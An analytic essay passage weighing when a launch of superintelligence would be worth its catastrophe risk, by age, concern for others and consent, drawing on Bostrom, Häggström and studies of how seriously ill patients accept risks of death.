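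A selfish child of 10 should choose the opposite. At current American death rates, the child has a 59% chance of living to 80 and almost the same chance of also surviving the launch. That is better than 50%, and the child also gets the decades in between. The choice reverses at about age 13, and medical progress over those 70 years would raise that age.

But choosing between today and 70 years from now is still almost a choice between now and never. If the risk falls from 50% to 1% by the same proportion each year, about 5.4%, both people have better dates in between. The table shows their chances of reaching the long life.

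| Launch date | Catastrophe probability | 55-year-old's chance | 10-year-old's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In 15 years | 22% | 67% | 78% |
| In 40 years | 5% | 10% | 89% |
| In 70 years | 1% | almost 0% | 59% |

Out of self-interest alone, the 55-year-old who wanted to launch today should prefer to wait about 15 years. Waiting the first year removes almost 3 points of risk, against a loss of about 0.3. The child would be better off waiting about 40 years, by which time the 55-year-old would be 95 or, more likely, dead. Their interests therefore conflict only after about year 15.

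### Safety or speed for selfish people under 40

A selfish person can miss the long life by dying before superintelligence is launched or by dying in a catastrophe the launch causes. An earlier launch reduces the first risk and safety work reduces the second, so it matters which risk is bigger. If superintelligence is 20 years away, a 30-year-old American has about a 4% chance of dying first. With the catastrophe probability fixed at 20%, even an immediate launch would raise their chance of reaching the long life by only about 3.5 points. Eliminating the catastrophe risk without changing the launch date would raise it by 19 points.

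For a 40-year-old, the figures are 6.5 and 18 points. They become equal at about age 52, and after that speed helps more. This crossover age depends on the forecasts. It rises to about 67 if the launch is only ten years away, since fewer people will die in the meantime, and falls to about 32 if the launch is 20 years away but the catastrophe probability is only 5%. The claim that selfish people under 40 should prefer safety therefore holds for anyone who thinks the risk is substantial, but not for some optimists in their thirties.

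These figures compare the largest possible gains from safety and speed, but one person can contribute very little to either. A career in safety research might lower the probability of catastrophe by a few millionths, while careful driving and not smoking might raise a young person's chance of living until the launch by a percentage point. On those guesses, a perfectly selfish person should look after their health first and do neither kind of work. The argument is stronger as advice about what to support. A selfish 30-year-old who backs speed at the expense of safety is usually working against their own interests.

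### Other ways to survive the wait

Someone who expects to die before a safe launch might find another way to reach it. Yudkowsky recommends brain preservation, biomedical research and AI built narrowly for medicine, and argues that these would give the sick and dying better odds than a rush to superintelligence. He gives no figures for them, so any estimate of their value has to come from another source.

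Brain preservation, like cryonics, only helps if the person can later be revived. Yudkowsky argues that AI able to offer immortality could "almost surely" revive someone from a properly preserved brain. If preservation gives a person who dies waiting a chance *c* of being revived after a successful launch, the value of a year becomes *h* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*). For the 80-year-old, a *c* of 50% would halve that value from 3.7 points to 1.8. A *c* of 3%, in line with the more sceptical guesses, would barely change it.

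For someone who is dying now, the choice between an immediate launch and preservation depends mostly on how likely the launch is to kill everyone. If that probability is 95%, the launch offers the dying person only a 5% chance, and preservation followed by a much safer launch could beat that even if revival were unlikely. If the probability is 20%, preservation would have to work more than 80% of the time. Yudkowsky believes that superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone, so preservation looks good to him, but it will look much worse to a dying person who thinks the launch would probably go well.

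Brain preservation faces serious practical objections. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain. The person has to die where a team can reach them quickly, an organisation has to keep the brain intact for decades, and somebody in the future has to want to bring them back. Dementia may already have destroyed much of what preservation is meant to save. Even a patient who was revived would be cut off from the life they knew. Still, preservation doesn't endanger anyone else, and a person can sign up without persuading a government or a company to change its plans.

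Longevity research would lower people's yearly risk of death. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best launch date back considerably, and that people could start waiting as soon as they saw the treatments coming. If they became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, fewer of them would die during a 50-year wait than would die during a 10-year wait now. Someone whose risk was already as low as Bostrom expects it to be after a launch would have no reason to risk anything for a longer life, though they might still want superintelligence eventually for a better life.

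Ordinary medicine has made little progress against ageing. American life expectancy rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024, but Arias and colleagues attribute 45% of the gains to fewer deaths from accidental injuries and less than 16% to fewer deaths from heart disease and cancer combined. More money might help, but it doesn't reliably produce medical breakthroughs. Older people have the most reason to hurry, yet they are also the least likely to live long enough to benefit. An American of 80 has less than a 4% chance of living to 100, so a treatment that takes 20 years to develop will come too late for nearly all 80-year-olds, though it could easily come in time for a 40-year-old.

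Narrow medical AI might shorten that wait, since a system that designs drugs doesn't need the general abilities that make superintelligence dangerous. Bostrom doubts that AI short of full AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. That doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to a superintelligent system's cures, unless superintelligence can make trials unnecessary or much faster. A more serious problem is that narrow systems might not be enough. Designing a drug for a known target is a narrow task, but working out why bodies age may require the same broad scientific ability that people fear in superintelligence. If it does, a medical system powerful enough to save an 80-year-old might carry much of the risk it was meant to avoid.

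## What concern for other people and future generations does to the calculation

The 55-year-old and the 10-year-old want different launch dates because each counts only their own chances. Most people also care about others, and how much that should lower the risk they accept depends on whom they count. People arguing about the bet often mix up three different answers.

An egoist counts only their own life. The person-affecting view counts everyone alive equally, and the impersonal view also counts people who might live later. Suppose an 80-year-old man has nine years left, discounts the future at 3% a year, and sees a 10% chance that success would bring the long life. As an egoist, he can accept a catastrophe probability of up to 26%. If he counts everyone alive equally, his own nine years hardly affect the total, and his limit falls close to the average person's 7%. Counting later generations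 as well lowers it further.

At a risk of 15%, then, only egoism supports his bet. He may prefer to defend it by citing the 170,000 people who die every day, but that is a person-affecting argument, which supports the bet only if the risk is no higher than 7%.

Critics are wrong to call the person-affecting view selfish. Many who hold it think altruism means helping people who exist, since nobody suffers by never being born. But the view can favor accepting a high risk of extinction. Suppose someone had offered the people of 1800 a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of immediate extinction. That is 70 expected years each, more than they had, so the go/no-go arithmetic implies they should have accepted. Almost certainly, nobody alive today would then have been born. A defender can reply that we would not have been there to mind. People who are satisfied with that reply can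 accept the person-affecting view, while those who find it absurd probably hold some version of the impersonal view.

Bostrom planned to analyse the timing of superintelligence from the impersonal perspective too, but left that for future work, which he says "might never get done".

### Grandparents and grandchildren

Caring about one's family doesn't require any concern for future generations. Bostrom points out that an old person might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and a young person an earlier one for a grandparent's. He guesses that these effects are "roughly a wash" across the whole population.

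Caring about other people can greatly change how much risk an individual would accept. At a 20% catastrophe probability, a selfish 80-year-old would accept 3.7 percentage points of added risk to launch AI a year sooner, while a selfish 30-year-old would accept 0.1. If the 80-year-old cares as much about one 30-year-old grandchild as about themselves, the figure falls to 1.9 points, and with three such grandchildren it falls to 1.0. A 30-year-old who cares equally about one 80-year-old grandparent would also accept 1.9 points. Strong enough concern for each other would therefore remove much of the conflict between old and young.

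Häggström objects that this discussion covers only people alive today, whereas he also cares about future generations. A person-affecting calculation could include this concern by treating humanity's survival as something people alive now want. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have such preferences, but his models leave them out.

### Putting a number on everyone else's future

Let *W* be what everyone else's future is worth to the person choosing, measured in years of that person's own life. Assume for the moment that this future is safe without AI, and that a successful launch would make it neither better nor worse. With Bostrom's figures, refusing is worth 40 + *W* and success is worth 1,400 + *W*. The break-even risk becomes:

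1 − (40 + *W*) / (1,400 + *W*)

This is the familiar 97% if *W* is zero, about 57% if *W* is 1,000 years, 12% if it is 10,000 and 1.3% if it is 100,000.

You can get a rough idea of your own *W* by imagining a trade. Someone offers you a guaranteed 1,400 years of healthy life, but in exchange, everyone else dies today and no one is born after that. If you'd refuse, your *W* is more than 1,360, and you should turn down any launch with a catastrophe probability above about 49%. Most people would probably refuse without much thought.

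Concern for others lowers everyone's break-even risk by the same factor, whatever their age. If a success is worth *S* years to someone, adding concern for others worth *W* years multiplies their selfish break-even risk by *S* / (*S* + *W*). Ines valued a success at 20 years, and her selfish break-even risk was 30% before her diagnosis and 80% after it. With a *W* of 100 years, those figures fall to 5% and 13%. Her illness still makes her more willing to gamble, but it raises her break-even risk by about 8 percentage points instead of 50.

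Very little concern for others is enough to change the answer for someone who discounts the future and doubts the cures. The person with 40 years left and a 7% limit expects to gain less than 1.5 discounted years from a success. If they value everyone else's future at 20 discounted years, about as much as the rest of their own life, their limit falls below 4%.

On the impersonal view, *W* is enormous. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on this planet, more than a million for each person alive now. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives if only living people count, and 10 billion if future people count too. If each future person lived for 70 years, a chooser who valued a year of a stranger's life at one seven-trillionth of a year of their own would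 still have a *W* of 100,000.

Few people's concern grows in proportion to the number of people affected. Häggström has some sympathy for the reasoning, but he now considers it "an impractical detour" because AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030.

### If the future is also in danger without AI

Bostrom argues that refusing the bet would not make humanity safe, because other powerful technologies also threaten human survival. The calculation so far leaves out this danger. Suppose that without superintelligence there is a probability *b* that everyone else's future is lost, and that a successful launch would remove the danger. The break-even risk is then (1,360 + *bW*) / (1,400 + *W*). The table compares a safe future with one where *b* is 10%. Its last column assumes that superintelligence would only halve that danger.

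| Worth of everyone else's future | Safe without AI | 10% danger, removed by success | 10% danger, halved by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 years | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| 10,000 years | 12% | 21% | 17% |
| 100,000 years | 1.3% | 11% | 6.6% |

The more someone cares about the future, the more the other dangers matter to the decision. With a very large *W*, the break-even risk equals the danger that superintelligence would remove. According to Häggström, Aaronson defends his 2% Faust parameter this way, arguing that so much else threatens humanity that AI's help against it is worth the risk. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately. At a 2% risk each, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than not.

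A person who wants to take the bet therefore has another belief they can distort to justify it. Someone with a *W* of 100,000 can raise their limit from 1.3% to 11% by becoming more pessimistic about pandemics and nuclear war, and this pessimism doesn't look like wishful thinking.

Optimism about what AI would do for later generations has an even larger effect. If success would double the value of everyone else's future, the limit on acceptable risk at a *W* of 100,000 is about 50%. But that figure applies only if AI must be launched now or never. If a safer launch later would bring the same improvement, there is little reason to take a 50% risk today.

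In his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom showed that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years, which is 1% of that time. The person-affecting view puts far more weight on speed, because nearly all the people it counts will be dead in a century.

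Even on the impersonal view, other dangers limit how long it makes sense to wait. Suppose the risk from a launch starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction a year, someone who cares only about whether humanity survives should wait about 29 years, when the launch risk would be about 0.9%. If they carry a 1% chance, that person should wait about 8 years, when the launch risk would be about 9%.

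In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the same two kinds of danger and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors should accept more risk, so Binder worries that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. For example, a developer willing to accept a risk of up to 97% would refuse to launch at 99%, but would launch if better techniques cut the risk to 60%.

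### Killing 97% of people to give 3% a very long life

In another footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One critic of the paper bases an objection on this, using a hypothetical deal that would certainly kill 97% of people now and give the remaining 3%, about 250 million, another 1,400 years each. Nearly everybody would find this deal horrifying, but the go/no-go model treats it as equivalent to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because both give the average person 42 years instead of 40.

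The critic adds that the launch is worse than the deal for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, since the survivors of the deal could have descendants. For someone with 40 years left who values later generations at 1,000 years of their own life, refusing is worth 1,040 years, the launch 72, and the deal 1,042 if the survivors can rebuild. So if the deal is unacceptable, the launch should be too. Choosing the survivors by lottery, or keeping families and friends together, would make the deal fairer but still not acceptable.

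Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were the same. Some egalitarians would also object to a lottery because it leaves people with very unequal outcomes, even though everyone has the same chance.

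His first answer is fair, but the critic's comparison also works at lower risks. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's timing model is when the risk is still 32%. Under the corresponding deal, about 2.6 billion people would die.

The distinction between killing and allowing progress has some merit, because developers whose launch killed people would not have wanted anybody to die. But they would have caused those deaths knowing the odds, so "allowing technological progress" describes a bystander better than it describes the company that launches the system.

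### Nobody has asked the rest of humanity

Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. In his comparison, the driver asks the passengers first, while the companies don't ask the people they put at risk. He complains that Bostrom's paper "says not a word about consent", and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

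Häggström wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't ask for unanimity. Informed consent in medicine lets each patient refuse, but no large project could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto. He also cites polls suggesting that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. People who want to slow down might still accept some risk later, so those polls don't settle how they would vote on the bet.

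One can reply that refusing the bet also condemns people without asking them. Bostrom answers Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the line "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". A patient with a year to live might badly want the launch, and a worldwide ban would take away that patient's chance of being saved.

Consent matters both for launching superintelligence and for forgoing it, but the two cases aren't equal. A company that launches it exposes everyone to a new danger, while a company that decides not to build it withholds a possible benefit, which people don't normally need permission to do. A government ban is somewhere in between, because it forcibly stops others from providing the benefit, and it would need democratic support too. A launch that kills everyone also can't be reversed, whereas voters who refuse one this year can change their minds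 next year, although about 0.76% of the world's population will have died by then.

Even a well-run vote would exclude some of the people with most at stake, including children and people who don't exist yet. On the impersonal view, a large majority of the living could agree to the bet and still be wrong to take it.

### The paradox of doom

Learning about extinction risk might make people care less about the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains why with a model in which each person has a yearly chance *m* of dying and humanity has a yearly chance *M* of going extinct. A selfish person values a benefit next year at (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) of the same benefit today. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a population of constant size, values it at 1 − *M*, because births replace deaths. Extinction risk still lowers the value because extinction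 would kill the descendants too.

Suppose *m* is 1%, and people raise their estimate of *M* from 0.1% to 1%. For someone who cares about their descendants, a benefit 50 years away falls from 95% of its full value to 61%. For a selfish person, it falls from 58% to 37%. In both cases, the benefit loses about a third of its earlier value. Projects that pay off in the distant future then look less attractive. These include projects to prevent extinction, and neglecting them makes extinction more likely.

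Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk. This exception is large, because few people would pay for a safety programme they expected to achieve nothing. The paradox is more convincing when there are several dangers at once. If AI adds a 1% yearly risk of extinction and everything else adds 0.1%, eliminating the AI risk lengthens humanity's expected future from about 90 years to 1,000. If everything else also adds 1%, eliminating the AI risk lengthens that future only from 50 years to 100. Someone who thinks humanity is doomed anyway therefore has less reason to prevent any particular disaster, and less to lose by betting on superintelligence.

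These results come from a theoretical model of how consistent people would discount the future. The model contains no data on whether people who fear extinction become more impatient.

### What makes people care about their successors

Psychologists have tried to change how much people care about future generations. People usually give less to those further in the future. Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2012), in *It's Only a Matter of Time*, predicted that thinking about death would reverse this tendency by making people want to leave a lasting mark.

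The Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy* describes an experiment in which participants had a chance to win $1,000 and could promise part of it, if they won, to a charity for poor communities. The charity would help people either now or later. Beforehand, some participants read about an airline passenger's death in a freak accident, and others read a neutral story. Those who read about the death promised more to the charity that would help later than to the one that would help now.

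In the other experiment, participants played a vice-president of an energy company that had discovered a cheap new source of energy. They divided the energy between the company's present needs and another recipient that could make better use of it. Participants who had been thinking about death gave more to future recipients, and giving more was associated with feeling connected to them.

If that effect is real and lasting, a short remaining life could make people more careful with the future as well as more willing to gamble. But later evidence is weaker. In *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism*, people who wrote about death gave the needs of future generations higher priority than people who wrote about grocery shopping. Their priorities did not differ significantly from those of people who wrote about a visit to the dentist, so thinking about something unpleasant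 may have been enough to produce the effect. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* reports a preregistered replication in which thoughts of death did not change how people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. Those rewards were for the participants themselves, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on generosity, but it is evidence against the idea that thinking about death makes people more patient in general.

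Asking people directly about their legacy may work better. Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, asked about half of 312 Americans to write a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The others wrote nothing. Everyone could then give part of a possible $10 bonus to an environmental charity. The essay writers gave an average of $3.34, and the others $2.31.

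The instructions told the essay writers to think about having a positive impact on future generations, so some of them may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The control group wrote no essay, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of thinking about a legacy from the effect of writing about helping people. Writing the essay also raised scores on a scale of belief in climate change, although the task gave participants no information about the climate. One item on that scale measures how responsible people feel for their own contribution, so the higher scores may reflect stronger concern more than changed views of the facts.

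In Zaval and colleagues' earlier survey of 245 Americans, people with a stronger wish to leave a legacy reported stronger environmental intentions, and the link held after the researchers took account of whether participants had children. The survey doesn't justify assuming that parents care more about the future than childless people do. It also doesn't show whether becoming a parent changes how much someone cares about the future. Researchers would have to follow the same people from before their first child to some years afterwards, since people who go on to have children may already differ from those who don't.

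People can also care about successors outside their own family. Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni found in *The Andrew Carnegie Effect* that a simple exercise in which people reflected on their legacy led them to leave more of their wealth to collective causes. Growiec and Prettner's model allows for this, because the "dynasty" whose welfare a person cares about can be a community or a nation.

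A wish to leave a legacy won't necessarily make someone cautious about AI. *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* distinguishes wanting to make a lasting contribution from wanting future generations to remember one well. In the experiments, participants could do either by giving something up for people who would live later. Developing superintelligence is a more glamorous way to leave a legacy, and Bostrom lists glory among the reasons some people might have for speeding it up. Someone who hopes to be remembered for ending ageing needs it to happen during their lifetime, and preferably under their leadership.

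## What people who expect to die early will risk and what they believe

The people in the calculations so far have been perfectly consistent, accepting more risk the less life they had to lose. Economists studied a version of this idea long before anyone applied it to AI. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call it the dead-anyway effect. They found that how much people should pay to reduce their risk of death depends on how likely they are to die anyway, because money is worth less to someone who probably won't live to spend it.

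Imagine a woman who has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun but can pay to remove one bullet first. She has no heirs, so her money is worthless to her if she dies. Removing a bullet always lowers her chance of dying by the same amount, but she should be willing to pay more for it when there are more bullets. With one bullet, removing it raises her chance of survival from five sixths to certainty, so she should be willing to pay until being poorer makes her life worth only five sixths as much to her. With four, removing one raises her chance from a third to a half, so she should be willing to pay until her life is worth only two thirds as much. With six, she should pay everything she has, as long as she'd rather be poor than dead.

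Most people have the opposite intuition. Pratt and Zeckhauser cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who observed that people see less value in removing one of four bullets than in removing the only one. Removing the last bullet makes a person safe, and people give extra weight to certainty.

An opposing effect is that the more a person has already paid, the more each remaining dollar matters. Either effect can outweigh the other. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's worked example, someone with 50 units of wealth would pay 15.7 to lower their risk of death from 25% to 18.75%. The same formula gives 13.7 for removing the last 6.25 points of risk and 36.1 for removing 6.25 points from a certainty of death, so the dead-anyway effect easily outweighs the opposing one in this example.

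*The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (Breyer and Felder, 2002) points out that the explanation assumes people can't buy life insurance or annuities, which would let them move money between the case where they live and the case where they die. This objection is fair when people stake money, but it matters less for a bet on superintelligence, where they stake years of life, because nobody can sell the years they won't live to see.

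After her diagnosis, Ines has about a 25% chance of dying within a year. An extra 10% risk of death today would therefore lower her chance of surviving the year by only 7.5 points, from 75% to 67.5%. The more important reason for her to gamble is that she has only four years to lose. But the opposing effect applies to years too. A patient with four months left who gives up two of them has given up half their remaining time, and may guard the other two months very carefully.

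### Gambling on a long survival

Lakdawalla, Romley and colleagues (2012), in *How Cancer Patients Value Hope*, tested whether seriously ill people prefer long shots. They asked 150 cancer patients to choose between hypothetical treatments with the same average survival. One guaranteed the average, while the other gave a few people much more and most people less. According to Healio's *Survey* (2012), a medical news report on the study, 77% chose the second, which the researchers called the hopeful gamble. Seven in ten of those who considered a melanoma treatment chose a 20% chance of living at least four and a half years over a guaranteed two.

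Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sells cancer drugs, funded the study. Diane Meier, who directed the Center to Advance Palliative Care, told Healio that this made the conclusions suspect, because a drug company benefits if the public pays for drugs without clear evidence that they work. She also said that patients who properly understand the risks rarely choose the hopeful gamble. Hammitt and Tunçel (2022) also note, in *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*, that the patients had to pick one treatment or the other, so those with no preference were still counted as preferring one.

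Some people who aren't patients also prefer these gambles. Hammitt and Tunçel describe a survey by Delprat and colleagues, who asked more than 1,400 Americans aged 40 to 60 to choose between living to 80 for certain and an even chance of living to 70 or 90. About 38% preferred certainty, 35% preferred to gamble, and the rest were neutral. When the gamble was between 65 and 95, 59% preferred certainty and 19% preferred to gamble. So it would be a mistake to attribute all of the cancer patients' 77% to their illness.

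Later experiments varied how bad the gamble's worse outcome was. *How Much Is Hope Worth?*, a commentary from the health economics society ISPOR, describes one by Reed and colleagues with 200 people who had a history of cancer. The experiment held average survival fixed, so a higher chance of surviving for ten years meant a shorter life for everyone else. On average, participants put a positive value on a 5% or 10% chance of ten years, but a negative value on a 20% chance. With an average of two years, a 10% chance of ten years leaves the others about 13 months each. A 20% chance leaves them about one month, and participants rarely chose that.

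In a South Korean survey published in 2025, *The Value of Hope in Cancer Care*, Hong, Bae and Yu questioned 426 recent cancer patients and 2,048 members of the public who had never had cancer. Both groups favored a gamble with a 10% chance of surviving ten years when the worst outcome was surviving one year. But they preferred a certain two years to a gamble with a shorter best outcome and a worst outcome of three months.

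The table sets these choices side by side. The middle outcomes are new calculations from the averages.

| Study | Certain option | Best outcome | Other outcomes | Usual preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakdawalla and colleagues, melanoma | 2 years | 20% chance of at least 4.5 years | An average of 16.5 months or less | Gamble |
| Lakdawalla and colleagues, breast cancer | 1.5 years | 10% chance of at least 4 years | An average of 15 months or less | Gamble |
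| Reed and colleagues, described by ISPOR | 2 years | 20% chance of 10 years | About 1 month | Certainty |
| Hong and colleagues | 2 years | 10% chance of 10 years | 10% chance of 1 year, otherwise 13.5 months | Gamble |
| Hong and colleagues | 2 years | 10% chance of 5 years | 10% chance of 3 months, otherwise 22 months | Certainty |

Reed's gamble is the most like the bet on superintelligence because losing means dying almost immediately, though it doesn't offer 1,400 years of life. It carries an 80% risk of near-immediate death for a life five times as long. A person who valued every year equally would be indifferent, and a person with the mild risk aversion that Bostrom assumes would refuse any risk above about 70%. So the refusals suggest only that most of these people have a limit below 80%, and a person doesn't have to be very cautious to refuse a risk that high.

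Hong and colleagues also asked participants to imagine the patient at different ages. Cancer patients valued the more popular gamble at about $12,400 in the main version, about $51,100 when the imagined patient was five, and much less when the imagined patient was 70. The imagined patient had the same two years to lose at every age, so participants must have cared less about gaining extra years late in life. That fits the "full cup" view, although the extra years at 70 would have been years of old age.

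### A cure that might kill the patient

Surveys of people with HIV come closer to measuring a break-even risk. In *What risk of death would people take to be cured of HIV*, Murray, Kratka and colleagues (2019) asked 200 patients in Boston to imagine a treatment that would either cure or kill them. The patients were in stable condition and nearly all were taking medication. People in that position can reasonably expect to live almost as long as people without HIV.

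The median respondent would accept at most a 10% risk of death. About 18% would accept no risk, while 26% would accept a risk of more than 50%. In a separate question, 26% said they would definitely or probably take a treatment that would kill 99 of every 100 patients.

The median is close to the risk implied by patients' own health ratings. Patients rated their health from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (the best health for someone their age). On average, they expected to score 77.7 in five years if they stayed on their medication and 89.1 if cured. Someone who took those ratings literally, and expected to live equally long either way, would have a break-even risk of about 13%.

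However, individual patients didn't follow the arithmetic. Those who expected a cure to improve their health more did not accept significantly more risk, and neither did older patients. After adjusting for other factors, people with jobs accepted a risk about 15 points higher than people without jobs, and financially comfortable people also accepted more. We would expect the reverse if people took more risk because they had less to lose, although a cure might be worth more to people with good jobs and money.

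Some of this may be due to confusion. Of the 179 people who named a maximum risk, 24 contradicted themselves, for instance by firmly refusing a 1% risk and then naming a higher one as their limit. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that trouble with the question could explain why they found no link with expected health.

One pattern does fit the theory. In a simple comparison, patients accepted a risk of death nearly 3 points higher for each 10-point rise in the probability they gave that HIV medication would stop working. They behaved as if they had less to lose, whether or not they were right about the medication.

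*Willingness to participate in HIV research at the end of life (EOL)* asked people whether, if they had less than six months to live, they would join a study of an experimental and probably dangerous treatment to help find a cure for HIV. Among respondents with HIV, 71.3% said they would, as did 41.3% of those without HIV. The second group had no infection to cure, so a hope of personal survival can't explain their willingness.

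Concern for others also came up in interviews with 22 people with HIV. AJMC's *Understanding Why HIV-Positive Individuals Would or Would Not Risk Their Lives* reports that almost a quarter would accept a 99% to 100% chance of dying in a trial if it could lead to a cure, even one that came too late for them. One interviewee, quoted in Medical Xpress' *People willing to risk near-certain death for an HIV cure* (2019), said "it is about the next man, the next woman". The researchers thought that these people understood the risk. Their choice is almost the opposite of the selfish bet on superintelligence, since they would give up their own lives so that strangers could live.

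### When little time left makes people careful

Advanced lung cancer is a hard test for the dead-anyway effect, because patients with very little time left have little to lose and so should accept harsh treatment for a small gain. In *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998) interviewed 81 people who had already had chemotherapy. They asked these patients to imagine being a woman who would live about four months without treatment, and to say how much extra survival would make chemotherapy worthwhile.

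The median patient wanted four and a half extra months of life to accept mild side effects, and nine to accept severe ones, including a 1% chance of death from the treatment. A typical patient would therefore accept the severe side effects only if the treatment more than tripled the time they had left. Older patients tended to want more. Answers varied widely, with a few people accepting severe side effects for one extra week and others refusing them even for two extra years.

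One woman who refused chemotherapy said that she had lived a full and productive life and didn't want anything to spoil the time she had left. In the go/no-go model, four months of life can be worth only a third of a year times a quality weight. She seems to have valued those months for what she could do in them, which chemotherapy threatened.

When Silvestri and colleagues offered patients a direct choice between supportive care and chemotherapy that added three months on average, only 22% chose chemotherapy, although all had received it before. More than two thirds would have taken it if it relieved their symptoms without lengthening their lives. Silvestri and colleagues wondered whether describing a small chance of a large gain, instead of an average, would have changed the answers. The popularity of Lakdawalla's hopeful gamble suggests that it might have. Describing the bet on superintelligence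 as a chance at centuries of youth would probably persuade more people than describing it as an average gain in life expectancy.

The very old also value the time they have. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (1998), which Bostrom cites, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues asked 414 patients how much of a year in their current health they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. On average, they valued a year in their current health the same as 9.7 months in excellent health, and 41% wouldn't give up any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*. They gave these answers even though fewer than a third described their quality of life as excellent or very good.

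These patients said how much time they would give up for certain, which isn't the same as how much risk of death they would accept. Someone who treats the two alike and would give up at most one month in twelve would accept at most about an 8% risk of immediate death to spend the year in excellent health. If superintelligence could restore these patients' health but not lengthen their lives, a launch with a 10% probability of catastrophe would be a bad bet for most of them, so nearly all of its appeal would have to come from extra years.

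They may well want those extra years. Patients who were reluctant to trade time were also more likely to want resuscitation and other life-prolonging measures. The study therefore supports Bostrom's claim that old people would welcome more life. But it undermines any suggestion that they have almost nothing to lose, because even in hospital these patients placed a high value on a month of life.

When the researchers asked again a year later, the survivors were willing to give up slightly less time than before. Tsevat attributed this in the Los Angeles Times to people adapting to conditions they once thought unbearable. People may therefore misjudge in advance how much they will want the bet at 85. A healthy 50-year-old might expect a frail old age to be barely worth living, and so expect to risk it gladly, but could feel quite differently at that age.

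The study left out patients in hospice and those too ill to interview, who might have answered differently. *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) used a national survey of older Americans, who said that ten years in imperfect health were worth about 6.9 in perfect health. They would give up 31% of their time for perfect health, more than the 19% that Tsevat's patients would give up. Part of the difference may come from the length of time on offer, because someone who gives up three years out of ten still has seven left.

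### What patients believe about the odds

In all these choices, the researchers supplied the odds. Real patients have to form their own beliefs about whether a treatment will work, and they are often too hopeful. *Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer* reviewed eight studies of patients' expectations of chemotherapy and found that patients tended to overestimate the benefits. In one of these studies, by Mack and colleagues, only a third of patients recognised that chemotherapy offered no chance of a cure.

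Some of these patients may never have received a clear explanation, so this may not all be wishful thinking, even though they have a very strong motive for it. In Silvestri's study, only about a quarter remembered anyone discussing supportive care as an alternative when they were first diagnosed. Patients could also easily misunderstand a doctor who says that a tumour is "responding", and think it is going away for good.

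*Change of genitourinary cancer patients’ perception and expectations* found that 67% of patients correctly understood the purpose of their first drug treatment, 79% their second and 93% their third. Patients who reach a third treatment may differ from those who stop earlier, so learning may not explain all of the rise. Still, most patients understood the purpose of their treatment even when they were sicker, more desperate and had more reason to deceive themselves, which suggests that a wish to survive doesn't fully explain the errors.

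Throughout, more than 80% of patients were willing to have the treatment. So most of those who understood its purpose still wanted it, and a false belief can't explain their choice. The same may be true of someone close to death who accepts a large risk from superintelligence.

The HIV patients in Boston made different mistakes. They were too pessimistic about their existing treatment: 41% thought that medication would stop controlling the virus in at least half of people within 20 years. By comparison, Murray and colleagues cite a study of early three-drug treatments in which all three drugs had failed in fewer than 10% of patients after ten years, and 90% of the patients whose drugs had failed were alive five years later. Many of the Boston patients also seem to have expected too much from a cure. About a third thought it would greatly reduce their risk of a heart attack.

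Both mistakes make a dangerous cure look more attractive, as one would expect from people who badly wanted it. But the patients may also have formed their expectations when HIV was far more likely to kill, and never fully revised them. Half had been diagnosed at least 19 years earlier, in the mid-1990s or before. The survey can't separate these explanations, because it didn't test whether patients who wanted the cure more had more distorted beliefs.

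People who seem overconfident sometimes have better information. *The relationship between hope, medical expenditure and survival among advanced cancer patients* found no clear link between patients' general hopefulness and their healthcare spending, but it found some evidence that patients with more hope about their own illness spent more. Those patients also tended to survive longer. The hope or the spending might have helped them, but they might also have felt stronger than the average patient with the same diagnosis. If so, they had a reason for optimism that a researcher comparing them with averages would miss.

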